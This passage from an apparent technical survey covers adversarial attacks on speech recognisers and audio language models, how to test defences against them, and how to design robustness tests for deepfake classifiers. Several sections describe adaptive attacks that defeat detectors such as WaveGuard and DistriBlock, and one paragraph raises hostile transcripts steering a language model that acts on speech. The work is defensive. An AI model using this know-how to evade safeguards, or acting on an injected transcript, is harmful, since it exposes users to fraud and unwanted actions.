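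Some language models take audio directly, often as a sequence of tokens, short units that stand for pieces of sound. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) attacks the component that produces these tokens. Its tests include Qwen2-Audio, a language model with audio input, and the speech recognisers Qwen3-ASR and VibeVoice-ASR. For Qwen2-Audio, the paper compares where the model's attention falls with and without the attack.

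In one example, the correct transcript was "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". After the attack, Whisper Large produced a sentence about the Olympics and then "have fun watching people?" three times. The WER was over 200%, but the attacker did not choose the output. The example shows that an attack on a tokeniser can transfer to a recogniser with a different design, but not that an attacker can make an audio language model follow a chosen instruction.

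### Masking one's own speech

Speakers could also use these methods to protect themselves, by adding a perturbation that spoils a recording's automatic transcript but leaves the words clear to listeners. An untargeted attack is enough for this, so they don't have to make an unknown model output a chosen phrase, which is the hardest part of transfer.

The feature-vocoder attack comes close to meeting this need for recordings. People understood almost every word, while the unfamiliar recognisers got about 40–53% of words wrong. Liao and colleagues present it as a test of robustness, not a privacy tool. At ten seconds per sentence, it is too slow for live conversation. It also passes the speech through a vocoder, so the published version would not be the original sound.

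An attacker targeting live speech must prepare a perturbation before knowing what the speaker will say. A muting prefix works without that knowledge, but the attacker needs the recogniser's weights to make it, and it must come at the start of the input. Training the recogniser on adversarial examples can also remove the effect, and in tests by Liao and colleagues it reduced the word error rate caused by the Muting Whisper attack from 99.5% to about 6%. Xie and colleagues used a language model to forecast speech, which might let an attacker prepare a perturbation in time, but their attack barely affected Whisper.

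A high WER is also a poor measure of how much privacy remains. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* tested AudioShield, a method designed to protect users from transcription, on the sentence about the park. Whisper Large transcribed the result as "roman did not listen to the wrong that hour she wanted to go home". The WER was 90%, but a reader would still learn that she wanted to go home. For private speech, testers should also check whether names, numbers and intentions survive in the transcript.

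The speaker also has a harder task than an attacker sending a command, who can try many recordings and needs only one to work. Masking has to work against every recogniser that someone might use on the recording, including those released years later. It may hinder routine transcription of large numbers of recordings, but it is weak protection against a person who keeps the file and tries several systems.

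## Testing a speech recogniser and its defences

The success rates in the last two sections range from zero to 100%. Much of this variation comes from what the attacker knew, how the sound reached the recogniser and what counted as success. Testers should decide these points before the first attack, because choosing them afterwards makes it easy to get a flattering result.

### Setting the terms of the test

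Testers should first write down what the attacker knows about the model, how many queries the attacker can send, and whether the sound arrives as a file or through a loudspeaker. In Imperio, Schönherr and colleagues describe an attacker who has full access to the model, prepares the audio in advance, plays it in a room, and can make a batch of examples and keep the most robust. Selecting examples this way can change the result a great deal. If a test allows it, the tester should pick the best examples with one set of playbacks and measure their success with another.

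What counts as a successful attack depends on the product and the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a specific transcript, the strictest criterion is an exact match. For a voice assistant, the criterion is whether the device carried out the command, which it may do despite a small error in the transcript. If the attacker only wants to cause errors, success is measured by how much WER rises compared with the same recordings without the attack.

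Results scored differently can be impossible to compare. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) caps WER at 100%, while *GhostPrefix* reports values up to 181%. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) counts an untargeted attack as successful when the character error rate (CER), which is like WER but counts characters instead of words, exceeds 50%.

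Testers next choose the target texts and the carriers, which are the recordings that will hide the attack. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023) gave each recording its own target from the same dataset, with as many tokens as the original text, so no attack had to fit a long sentence into a short clip. They used 100 recordings to choose settings and another 100 to measure results. For a real product, testers should add the commands that would do the most harm and the carriers an attacker would probably use, such as music.

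The audibility limit also needs to be set in advance. A limit on peak or SNR is enough to compare perturbations of one kind if people also listen to the successful examples. It does not suit an attack that rebuilds the waveform, because two recordings can differ at every sample and still sound alike. Liao and colleagues therefore scored the output of each attack with three automatic measures of speech quality and discarded settings that scored below 2.5 on any of them. They chose the strongest remaining setting on separate recordings, without using results from the target models or defences.

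### Files first, then the room

Testing starts with feeding audio files directly to the recogniser, because these tests are easy to run and repeat. A perturbation that fails as a file is unlikely to work through a loudspeaker, but one that succeeds may still fail when played in a room, as Qin's masked examples did. Ultrasound and laser attacks are exceptions because they need a real microphone. For playback tests, testers should note the room, equipment, distance and volume, then vary one at a time.

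Each attack also needs controls, to rule out duller explanations for the errors:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| The carrier without the attack | Whether the recogniser makes these errors anyway |
| The carrier with ordinary noise at the same SNR | Whether any noise of that power would do |
| The carrier passed through the attack's software with the attack switched off | Whether the processing causes the errors |
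| The carrier played and re-recorded | Whether the room and equipment cause them |
| The target command in clear speech | Whether the device can obey it in these conditions |

The third control matters most for attacks that use a vocoder or compression. The fifth helps interpret a failed attack, because if the phone also ignores a clear command from three metres away, the failure is not evidence that it can resist the attack.

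### What 82 successes in 100 plays can show

Carlini and colleagues played one hidden command to Sphinx 100 times, and it worked 82 times. If p is the observed rate, n the number of plays and z = 1.96, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.82 and n = 100, the interval is about 73% to 88%. It describes how reliably that one file works with that loudspeaker, microphone and room. It gives very little information about other commands, because the test contained only one.

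Suppose a tester makes audio files of ten commands and plays each file ten times. Eight commands work every time and two never do. Treating the 100 plays as independent would give a success rate of 80%, with an interval of 71% to 87%. But repeated plays of one file give nearly the same result, so for a claim about commands the sample is eight successes out of ten, and the interval is 49% to 94%. Testing more commands would narrow this interval, but playing the same files another hundred times each would not. A report should therefore give the number of commands, the number of plays of each, and the success rate for each command.

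The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A detector that flags none of 100 ordinary recordings could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%. At that upper limit, an assistant given 50 commands a day would wrongly reject nearly two of them.

### Attacking the defence as well

A defence can stop every existing attack just because those attacks were designed without it in mind. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. Security testers normally assume that attackers will learn how a defence works, so stopping older attacks gives little assurance that it will withstand adaptive ones.

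Even tests that include adaptive attacks can be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, twelve for images and one for speech. Almost all the original papers had tried some kind of adaptive attack, yet the team got past all thirteen. Several of its lessons apply directly to speech:

- Attack the whole system, including any processing before the recogniser. If a step has no usable gradient, run the real step forwards and substitute a similar, smoother function when calculating the gradient.
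- If the defence is random, average the gradient over several random draws at each step.
- Keep going until extra effort stops helping. Against one image defence, larger steps cut the model's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%.
- Try the attack with no limit on loudness. It should then always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original, so a lower success rate points to a fault in the attack.

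Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* that adversarial perturbations often depend on the whole recording. Their detector transcribes the first half of a clip separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. For ordinary speech, the two mostly agree, apart from a word cut off where the clip is split. In one attacked clip, the full transcript was "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half alone was transcribed as "he goes cancer".

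The detector's area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.93. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary clip, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method leaves the transcript unchanged. Its drawbacks are the computation for about half an extra transcription and any false alarms. It is unsuitable for one-word commands, which are too short to split.

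Yang and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks, most of which failed, and they found the detector especially hard to beat when it chose the length of the opening part at random. But their attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. They minimised

L(F(x′), y′) + L(F(x′ₖ), y′ₖ),

where x′ₖ is the opening part of the attacked recording and y′ₖ the matching start of the target text. To handle random lengths, they did this for a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the clip at once. The attack then produced the target and fooled the detector every time. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 to 46 on a 16-bit scale, or about 1 dB. Yang and colleagues had tried almost the same formula, and since their attack code was not public, nobody could establish why it had worked so badly for them.

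### Transforming the sound

Another defence changes the recording slightly to try to disrupt the perturbation. Examples include rounding the samples to fewer levels (quantisation), lowering the sampling rate and smoothing the waveform. Yang and colleagues found that quantisation raised the WER on ordinary recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection by 56% in relative terms, and a lower sampling rate raised it by 13%. Median smoothing barely affected it. Attacks that took these changes into account succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases, although the perturbations had to be louder.

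*WaveGuard* uses a transformation g to detect attacks instead of to repair the transcript. It flags a recording if

CER(F(x), F(g(x))) > t,

where t is a threshold. Ordinary speech should give nearly the same text before and after the change, while a delicate perturbation should not. The original transcript stays as it was, so the cost lies in false alarms and a second transcription. The transformations themselves took between 0.001 and 0.8 seconds on a processor that needed 2.5 seconds to run DeepSpeech. Against targeted attacks that ignored the defence, detection accuracy was 95% to 100%.

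Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own detector by requiring both transcripts to match the target. Two of the five transformations rebuild the speech from a compact description. One computes a mel spectrogram and estimates a new waveform from it. The other, linear predictive coding (LPC), keeps a filter that models the vocal tract and replaces the rest of the signal with noise. The table gives the peak level of each perturbation relative to the speech.

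| Transformation | Perturbation level | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| LPC, louder attack | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel spectrogram | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel spectrogram, louder attack | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

The attackers needed a perturbation only about 1 dB louder to beat filtering. The mel and LPC defences worked until the perturbation was clearly audible, which helps if someone is listening. The 0.97 figure slightly overstates their success, though, because at that level only 34% of the attacked files produced the exact target transcript even before the transformation. A crude gradient estimate was enough to beat quantisation and filtering but failed on LPC and mel, so the attackers had to write differentiable versions of both.

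### Looking for an uncertain recogniser

*DistriBlock* needs no second transcription. At every time step, a recogniser assigns a probability to each possible token, and Pizarro and colleagues expected an attack to leave these probabilities less decisive. One measure of this is entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The team also used the largest, smallest and median probabilities, and the amount by which the probabilities change from one step to the next. The simplest detector averages one such measure over a clip and flags values that would be rare in ordinary speech. It needs no examples of attacks to train on, leaves the ordinary WER unchanged, and adds about 20 milliseconds per clip on a data-centre graphics card.

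The detector distinguished targeted attacks on seven recognisers from clean speech with an average AUC of 0.99, and from noisy speech with an average AUC of 0.97. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, accuracy averaged 91.6% on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary clips, which means that the detector caught about 84% of the attacks. It did much worse on attacks meant only to cause errors. Thresholds set to catch at least half of these attacks also flagged an average of 49% of ordinary clips.

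An attacker who knew about the detector could add a term to the loss that penalised unusual scores. This reduced the simplest detector's accuracy to 45%, slightly worse than guessing. The perturbations became much louder, with average peaks 5 to 18 dB below the speech, compared with 31 to 54 dB before. Pizarro and colleagues used this loudness in a second check, which filters the audio and compares the transcripts before and after. This check separated the attacks from clean speech with an average accuracy of 88% to 97%, depending on which version of the detector the attack targeted.

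The attacker in that test did not know about the second check, which resembles the filtering version of *WaveGuard*, the easiest of the five to beat. Fooling both checks at once might require even more noise, but until someone tests this, the 88% to 97% result applies only to a partly informed attacker.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing adds different random noise to each of several copies of a recording, transcribes them all and combines the results. If the noise is much stronger than the perturbation, attacked and ordinary recordings look nearly the same to the recogniser. The transcripts are hard to combine, however. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority. They instead used 16 copies, lined up the transcripts and voted on each word.

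They tested this defence on DeepSpeech2, after training the model further on noisy speech. On 100 ordinary recordings, the stronger noise setting raised the WER from 8% to 14%. An adaptive attack still made the model output nearly all of the target text, with a WER of 6% against that text. But the attack had to be more conspicuous, because it needed a perturbation with about 80 times the power (an SNR of 8 dB, compared with 27 dB for the undefended model).

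Smoothing can also come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that a proportion p of the noisy copies give a transcript within some chosen WER of a sentence. Then more than half will still do so after any perturbation whose total size (the square root of the sum of its squared samples) is below

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is 0.9, R is 1.28σ. In a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, the smoothing noise itself has a total size of about 283σ, so the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 47 dB quieter than that noise. Estimating p with useful confidence would also take tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence. The practical case for smoothing therefore rests on the adaptive tests.

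### Purifying the recording

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing a little noise at a time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, used one to clean recordings before recognition. Their method, AudioPure, first mixes in enough noise to swamp the perturbation:

xₙ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z,

where z is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the amount of noise rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally leaving the speech without the perturbation.

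The team calculated gradients through the whole cleaning process, as an informed attacker would. With AudioPure, the classifier labelled up to 20 percentage points more of the attacked clips correctly than it did with earlier defences. However, the classifier only had to recognise single spoken words, which is much easier than transcribing sentences. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a later method, WavePurifier, that extends the idea to longer speech.

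Purification can remove speech detail along with the perturbation. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, AudioPure raised Whisper-small's WER on clean English speech from 4.8% to 6.2%. *TransferBreaker* reports a much larger loss of accuracy in Portuguese, where Whisper-medium had a WER of 29.4% on clean speech with a diffusion purifier, compared with 15.1% with the paper's own defence. Under attacks transferred from another model, the WER was 54.4% with the purifier and 21.7% with the paper's defence. An ordinary speech denoiser did little harm to clean speech but left the WER under attack at 62.5%.

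### Training on attacks

Adversarial training creates perturbations during training and teaches the recogniser to give the right text anyway:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct text, and the maximum is over all perturbations δ within some limit. In practice, an attack algorithm searches for that maximum at each training step. Strong attacks on speech take so long to compute that developers often settle for weaker ones, and a model trained on weak attacks may not resist strong ones.

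Liao and colleagues tested four versions of the retraining defence on Whisper-small. WER on ordinary speech rose modestly, from 4.8% to between 5.7% and 5.9%. A standard gradient attack raised WER to 61% on the original model but only to 8–10% on the retrained ones. However, that attack used gradients from the original Whisper-small. The study did not test an informed attacker, who would calculate new gradients from the retrained weights. Its results therefore show that old perturbations stop working after retraining, but not that new ones are hard to find.

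### A change that is not added noise

All these defences were developed mainly against small signals added to the waveform. The feature-vocoder attack instead alters speech features and rebuilds the recording from them, so it helps test how far the defences depend on the attack being an added signal. In the table, PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard attack just mentioned, and VMI-FGSM is a variant designed to transfer better between models. All figures are WERs for Whisper-small on English speech.

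| Defence | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Feature-vocoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| *WaveGuard* | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |

If tested only with PGD, adversarial training and AudioPure would have looked like nearly complete defences. They did almost nothing against the feature-vocoder attack, even though Liao and colleagues had not tuned that attack to any defence. An adaptive version might be stronger still. Against WaveGuard, the new attack had hardly any advantage over VMI-FGSM. The WaveGuard row also does not show how many recordings the detector would have flagged, which is its main purpose, because WER measures only errors in the transcript.

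The attack only causes errors, so these results matter most for services whose product is the transcript. They do not show that an attacker could make the recogniser output a chosen command despite the same defences. Still, a test in 2026 should include at least one attack that rebuilds the speech, alongside an adaptive attack on the waveform.

### Controls outside the recogniser

Since informed attackers have beaten or weakened most of these defences, a product should also limit what a false transcript can do. Before making a payment, unlocking a door or deleting a file, the device can ask for a tap on an unlocked phone or a code typed on a screen, instead of a spoken "yes" that an attacker could also play. A tap also helps against ultrasound and laser attacks, which contain no perturbation to detect. People may tap without reading if they are asked too often, so the device should ask only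 before actions that could cause harm or be hard to undo.

If a language model acts on the transcript, its permissions should not assume that the user really said those words. Testers can check this without an audio attack by typing a hostile transcript into the system and seeing what it does. With dictated medical notes or meeting minutes, there may be no action to confirm, but keeping the recording lets a person check drug names, doses and sums of money against what the speaker said.

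## Designing a robustness test for a deepfake classifier

Tests of deepfake classifiers rely mainly on corruptions, because a bad phone line or a re-recording alone can cause an error. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) names two fundamental difficulties for such classifiers: they encounter speech from new generators, and they all label some genuine speech fake. A test has to measure both, and many of the choices that determine whether it can are made before any audio is altered.

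### Deriving the conditions from the use

No test can cover every condition. In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) list eight factors that vary between recordings: device, surroundings, codec, platform processing, speaking style, language, accent and synthesis tool. With five settings for each factor, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and a test with ten clips of each would need almost four million clips. Testers should therefore choose one use for the classifier and work out which combinations occur in it.

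| Use | Question for the classifier | Genuine speech to collect | Conditions to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | Is the caller speaking in their own voice? | Conversation on ordinary handsets | Telephone bandwidth, call codecs, lost packets, noise removal |
| Uploaded media | Did this person say these words? | Interviews, speeches and social media clips | Repeated compression, music, loudness changes, trimming |
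| Evidence | Is this recording authentic, and has anyone edited it? | Speech from the same kind of device and place as the disputed file | The file's known history, such as export from a messaging app |

A robustness test should combine conditions that occur together in practice. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *AUDDT*, point out that conference software often removes noise from a voice before compressing it, and that a sensitive classifier may mistake the traces of noise removal for signs of synthesis. A test that applies only compression would not reveal this error.

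Public bodies are also planning tests for particular uses. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announces a framework for testing detection tools against threats such as fraud and impersonation. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to train forensic examiners to run their own evaluations for the scenarios they meet in casework.

### Matching genuine and synthetic speech

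If the genuine clips come from one collection and the synthetic clips from another, a classifier may separate them by microphone, loudness or language. Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Real?*, avoided much of this problem by using 2,575 pairs of clips. Each pair has a sentence read by an audiobook reader and the same sentence synthesised in that reader's voice by one of ten text-to-speech systems. The team converted every clip to 16,000 samples a second. Testers should also match the two classes in loudness, clip length and file format, and give each synthesiser reference recordings from the same microphones as the genuine speech.

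Speaker identity can mislead a classifier if some voices appear in only one class of its training data. In *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, Dar and Ross (2026) measured how much classifiers' outputs changed across speaker contexts. The sensitivity score was 29 to 52 times higher for clips the classifiers got wrong. This correlation doesn't show that speaker identity caused the errors, since borderline clips may be sensitive to many things, but it is a good reason to use the same speakers in both classes.

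Speaking style needs matching too. In *AffectDF*, Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on about 260 hours of emotional speech, with 21 synthesis methods and five emotional states, and several classifiers performed close to chance. Comparisons between groups of speakers also depend on recording quality. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) found no bias by age, gender, ethnicity or first language, but the few genuine clips that its classifier got wrong had much lower speech quality. If one group in a test had worse microphones, the classifier could appear biased against that group's accent.

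A matched set usually covers only one or two kinds of genuine speech. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) paired nine kinds with each of 164 synthesisers and calculated a separate EER for every pair. The best of the three classifiers tested had an average EER of 1% with news sentences and 14% with meetings recorded by a distant microphone. Pooling the recordings would have hidden this difference. For example, if a classifier raises false alarms on 1% of 9,000 audiobook clips and 20% of 1,000 phone calls, its pooled false-alarm rate is only 2.9%.

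These pairs were not matched, however, so a classifier could score well or badly on them because of the microphone. A good compromise is a core set of matched pairs, plus separate collections of genuine speech from the intended use. Testers can report the false-alarm rate for each collection.

The synthetic half should include recent generators that the classifier has not seen in training. When Berisha and colleagues regrouped Kwok's results by release year, errors rose sharply for synthetic speech released in 2024, most of all when it was tested alongside genuine speech from meetings, interviews and social media. Testers need to check that the generators are new to the classifier. ASVspoof 2019, a public collection widely used for training, has 13 synthesis methods in its evaluation set, but Elabid and Arar note that two of them reuse algorithms from the training set (*Do Layer Rankings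 Survive Silence Trimming?*, 2026).

### Keeping the test set sealed

Developers who see results on a test set will adjust their classifier to it, even if they never train on the clips. Testers should therefore choose models, settings and thresholds on a separate development set, and run the test set only after those choices are final. All versions of a recording, including its synthetic counterpart and every corrupted copy, should go in the same set. Some speakers and generators should appear only in the test set.

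Berisha and colleagues describe the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake challenge, in which the leading system's error on the development data fell steadily over 42 days. On day 43 the organisers introduced the evaluation set, with new attacks and compression methods, and the error jumped above its first-day level. Harder material caused some of the increase, but nobody would have seen the increase without a sealed evaluation set.

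### Keeping a clean copy of every clip

If s(x) is the score for a clean clip and T is a condition such as added noise, the effect of the condition on that clip is

Δ(x) = s(T(x)) − s(x).

This subtraction removes most of the variation between speakers, sentences and generators. Testers should average the result separately for genuine and synthetic speech. If the genuine and synthetic scores move towards each other, the classifier is losing its ability to separate them. If both rise together, it can still separate them, but the old threshold causes false alarms.

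Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, used paired clips to study audio watermarks, faint signals that some speech generators add so that software can identify their output. They switched off the generators' own watermarks and added them afterwards, so the two versions of each clip differed only in the watermark. They then watermarked 100 genuine English clips and sent both versions to a commercial detector, which wrongly flagged 4 of the originals and 13 of the watermarked versions as fake.

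With two unrelated samples of 100, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But these were the same clips, so at least nine must have changed from "genuine" to "fake". If exactly nine did and none changed back, the probability of a result this one-sided arising by chance falls to 2 × 0.5⁹, or 0.4%. A test report should therefore give the number of changes in each direction as well as the two error rates.

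A pair can still differ in unintended ways. Many classifiers examine only four seconds of a clip, so removing silence from the start may change which words fall within those four seconds. If the clip is short, the software may fill the gap with zeros. Elabid and Arar found that in one layer of one version of WavLM, such padding changed the features of the speech itself by an average of 31% for untrimmed clips and 44% for trimmed ones. Testers should fix the window and the padding before making the pairs, and run the clean copy through the same software with the condition switched off.

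### Shortcuts and why both classes need the condition

A shortcut is a feature that separates genuine from synthetic speech in a dataset but has no necessary connection with synthesis. For instance, a classifier that relied only on poor sound quality would get a perfect score on clean genuine speech and noisy synthetic speech. If the tester added the same noise to the genuine speech, the classifier could do no better than guess.

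Real datasets contain shortcuts like this. Genuine clips in ASVspoof 2019 have longer silences at the start and end than synthetic ones. Müller and Debus cite earlier work in which the length of those silences alone predicted the label with up to 85% accuracy. Elabid and Arar trained a small classifier on each of WavLM's 12 layers, using the original recordings. When they trimmed the silence from the test clips only, the EER rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

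Watermarks allow a cleaner experiment because the tester can add them at will. Müller and Debus trained AASIST twice on ASVspoof 2019, once on the original clips and once with a watermark on every synthetic clip. They trimmed the silences first so that AASIST could not use them as a second shortcut.

| Watermarked test clips | EER, original training | EER, watermarked fakes in training |
|---|---|---|
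| Synthetic only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Genuine only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both classes | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The classifier with the shortcut looks excellent in the first row, which is the test its developers would probably have run. The result in the last row looks only slightly worse than normal, but at its own threshold the classifier flagged 58% of the watermarked genuine clips as fake. Applying a condition to both classes therefore exposes a shortcut only if the tester reports false alarms and misses separately. Training on watermarked and unwatermarked copies of both classes fixed the problem. The resulting classifier had an EER of 14.4% on unwatermarked clips, and adding a watermark changed its false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

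Altering only the fakes can make a harmful condition look helpful. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) compared altering only the fakes with altering both fake and genuine speech. They measured performance with a cost that combines false alarms and misses at a fixed threshold. When they removed all sound below 2,000 hertz from the fakes alone, one classifier's cost fell by 35%. When they removed it from the genuine speech too, the cost rose to nine times the original. The fakes and the threshold were the same in both tests, so the difference between the two results came entirely from genuine speech that the classifier now called fake.

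The main result should therefore come from a test that applies each condition to both classes at the same rates and strengths. Tests on one class at a time are still useful for diagnosis.

Rubio and colleagues also tried to distinguish shortcuts from ordinary damage. A shortcut exists when a feature is linked to the label in the training data and the classifier uses that feature. To test whether classifiers used silence this way, they added four seconds of it to the start of clips in both classes, leaving the speech unchanged. The cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26 for a classifier trained on the original silences, but fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18, for one trained with random trimming. Telephone codecs affected the two classifiers by similar proportions, which suggests ordinary damage. The absolute costs matter because the first classifier's 64-fold increase mostly reflects how low its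 cost was on the clean test.

Classifiers can also learn to treat compression as a sign of a fake. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recordings and found that all three of their classifiers consistently gave high fake scores to heavily compressed genuine speech. Training meant to help can make this worse. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that one training method led classifiers to associate fakes with traces of neural codecs, which use neural networks to compress sound.

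### Severity levels and quality gates

Testers should apply each condition at several levels of severity, because a single level cannot show where a classifier begins to fail. The levels should range from barely noticeable to the worst expected in use, and measurements from real calls or uploads are the best guide to that range. Testers should fix the levels before seeing any scores and run every clip at every level. Drawing a random level for each clip covers more settings for the same effort, but it mixes differences between clips with differences in severity.

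Strong processing can ruin a recording, and a fraudster gains little from a cloned voice that nobody can understand or recognise. A quality gate removes such clips before they reach the classifier. Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026), in *Proteus*, required each altered clip to satisfy

WER(F(x), F(T(x))) < 0.15 and cos(e(x), e(T(x))) > 0.80,

where F is Whisper and e(x) is a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice. The first condition compares the transcripts before and after processing. The second compares the voices, with 1 meaning that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Of 17,405 combinations of clips and processing chains, the gate rejected 72%.

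These two checks do not measure whether a clip sounds natural, so a third gate can use listeners or an automatic quality score, like the three that Liao and colleagues used for attacks on recognisers. Every automatic gate makes mistakes; for example, Whisper may fail on a noisy clip that people understand easily. Testers should therefore listen to a sample of the rejected clips.

Gates can also unbalance a test. If noise makes Whisper fail more often on conversational genuine speech than on clear synthetic speech, the gate will remove more of the genuine clips, and the remaining ones will be unusually clear. Removing both clips in a matched pair if either fails avoids this. For phone calls, testers should also keep an ungated set of genuine speech, because customers will still call on terrible lines. The report should give the proportion of clips that the gate rejects for each class and severity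 level.

### When processed speech still counts as genuine

A person's speech is still genuine, by any ordinary definition, after noise or compression. It is less clear whether it is still genuine after a neural network cleans the recording by generating a new waveform, or makes an ordinary voice breathy. The words and the speaker are the same, but a machine has produced the sound.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues gave clips one of four labels: genuine, processed genuine, synthetic or processed synthetic. This let them measure errors about whether a clip was synthetic separately from errors about whether it had been processed. They trained a classifier on speech with converted voice quality and tested it on 8,000 clips, divided equally among the labels. It made only two errors in judging whether a clip had been processed. But it labelled 683 of the 2,000 processed genuine clips (34%) as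 processed synthetic, while it labelled 5% of the unprocessed genuine clips as synthetic. A test that labelled clips only as genuine or synthetic would count these errors without showing that they were concentrated in processed speech.

The right label for processed speech depends on how the classifier will be used. A bank that wants to know whether a caller is speaking in their own voice should treat speech from a noise-removing headset as genuine. A court may also need to know about the processing. The safest method is to record the source and the processing separately for each clip, then decide before the test which combinations count as genuine. Testers can separately report results for clips whose labels are debatable.

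### The RADAR Challenge 2026

The RADAR Challenge, a public competition in detecting deepfakes after ordinary media processing, illustrates many of these choices on a large scale. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. The development set had 44,034 English clips, with fakes from six synthesisers. The evaluation set had 102,726 clips, 50,000 genuine and 52,726 synthetic, in six language conditions: English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. Its fakes came from ten text-to-speech systems, five commercial and five open-source.

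Teams could train on any public data except material that overlapped with the development set. They did not know which genuine sources the evaluation used, and they could submit scores only once a day for eight days.

Each clip, genuine or synthetic, passed through a chain of possible changes. The percentages give the chance of each one.

| Change | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming silence | 50% | 75% |
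| Room reverberation | 25% | 20% |
| Adding silence at the ends | 50% | 20% |
| Adding noise or music | 25%, at 12–25 dB SNR | Music 20%, at 8–20 dB |
| Adding sound effects | – | 20%, at 4–12 dB |
| Limiting sound to the telephone band | – | 10% |
| Reducing the range between loud and quiet | 15% | 20% |
| Fading in and out | 25% | 20% |
| Setting the peak level | 60% | 100% |
| Setting the average loudness | – | 20% |
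| Resampling to 8,000 samples a second | – | 10% |
| Compression | Opus 50%, MP3 30% | Opus, MP3 or AAC, 50% in total |
| Simulated streaming dropouts | – | 10% |
| Changing the speed by up to 5% | – | 10% |

If the draws were independent, an evaluation clip underwent about three changes on average, not counting the peak-level adjustment, and fewer than 2% of clips underwent none. The evaluation set was more varied than the development set and used stronger settings for several changes, but some changes, such as compression and reverberation, were less common.

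| System | Development EER | Evaluation EER |
|---|---|---|
| Public baseline | 37.71% | 42.6% |
| Team A, the development leader | 1.27% | 5.67% |
| Team B | 4.46% | 9.05% |
| Team C, the evaluation winner | 4.63% | 5.10% |
| Team J | 16.03% | 8.04% |

The baseline combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST and was trained only on ASVspoof 2019. Its performance was close to chance on clips that the best team mostly classified correctly. Most clips therefore still contained enough evidence after processing to tell the classes apart, but the baseline could not use it. The best team's EER of 5.10% still means about 2,550 false alarms and 2,690 misses on this set.

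Team A's error more than quadrupled between the phases, so its development score was a poor predictor of its evaluation score. The languages, genuine sources, synthesisers and processing all changed at once, so the increase cannot be attributed to overfitting alone. The evaluation was not harder for every team, since Team J halved its error. Luong and colleagues had not yet analysed the results by condition, and they report no scores for clean copies of the evaluation clips. Without those scores, we cannot tell how much of the baseline's 42.6% error came from the processing and how much came from the new languages and generators.

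The sources were also only partly matched. The commercial systems used their own stock voices, so their speakers differed from the genuine ones. Two synthesisers, Chatterbox and CosyVoice, produced 83% of the Singapore English fakes, so a poor result in that language could be due to those two systems rather than the language itself. Chatterbox also adds a watermark by default, and Luong and colleagues do not say whether they switched it off.

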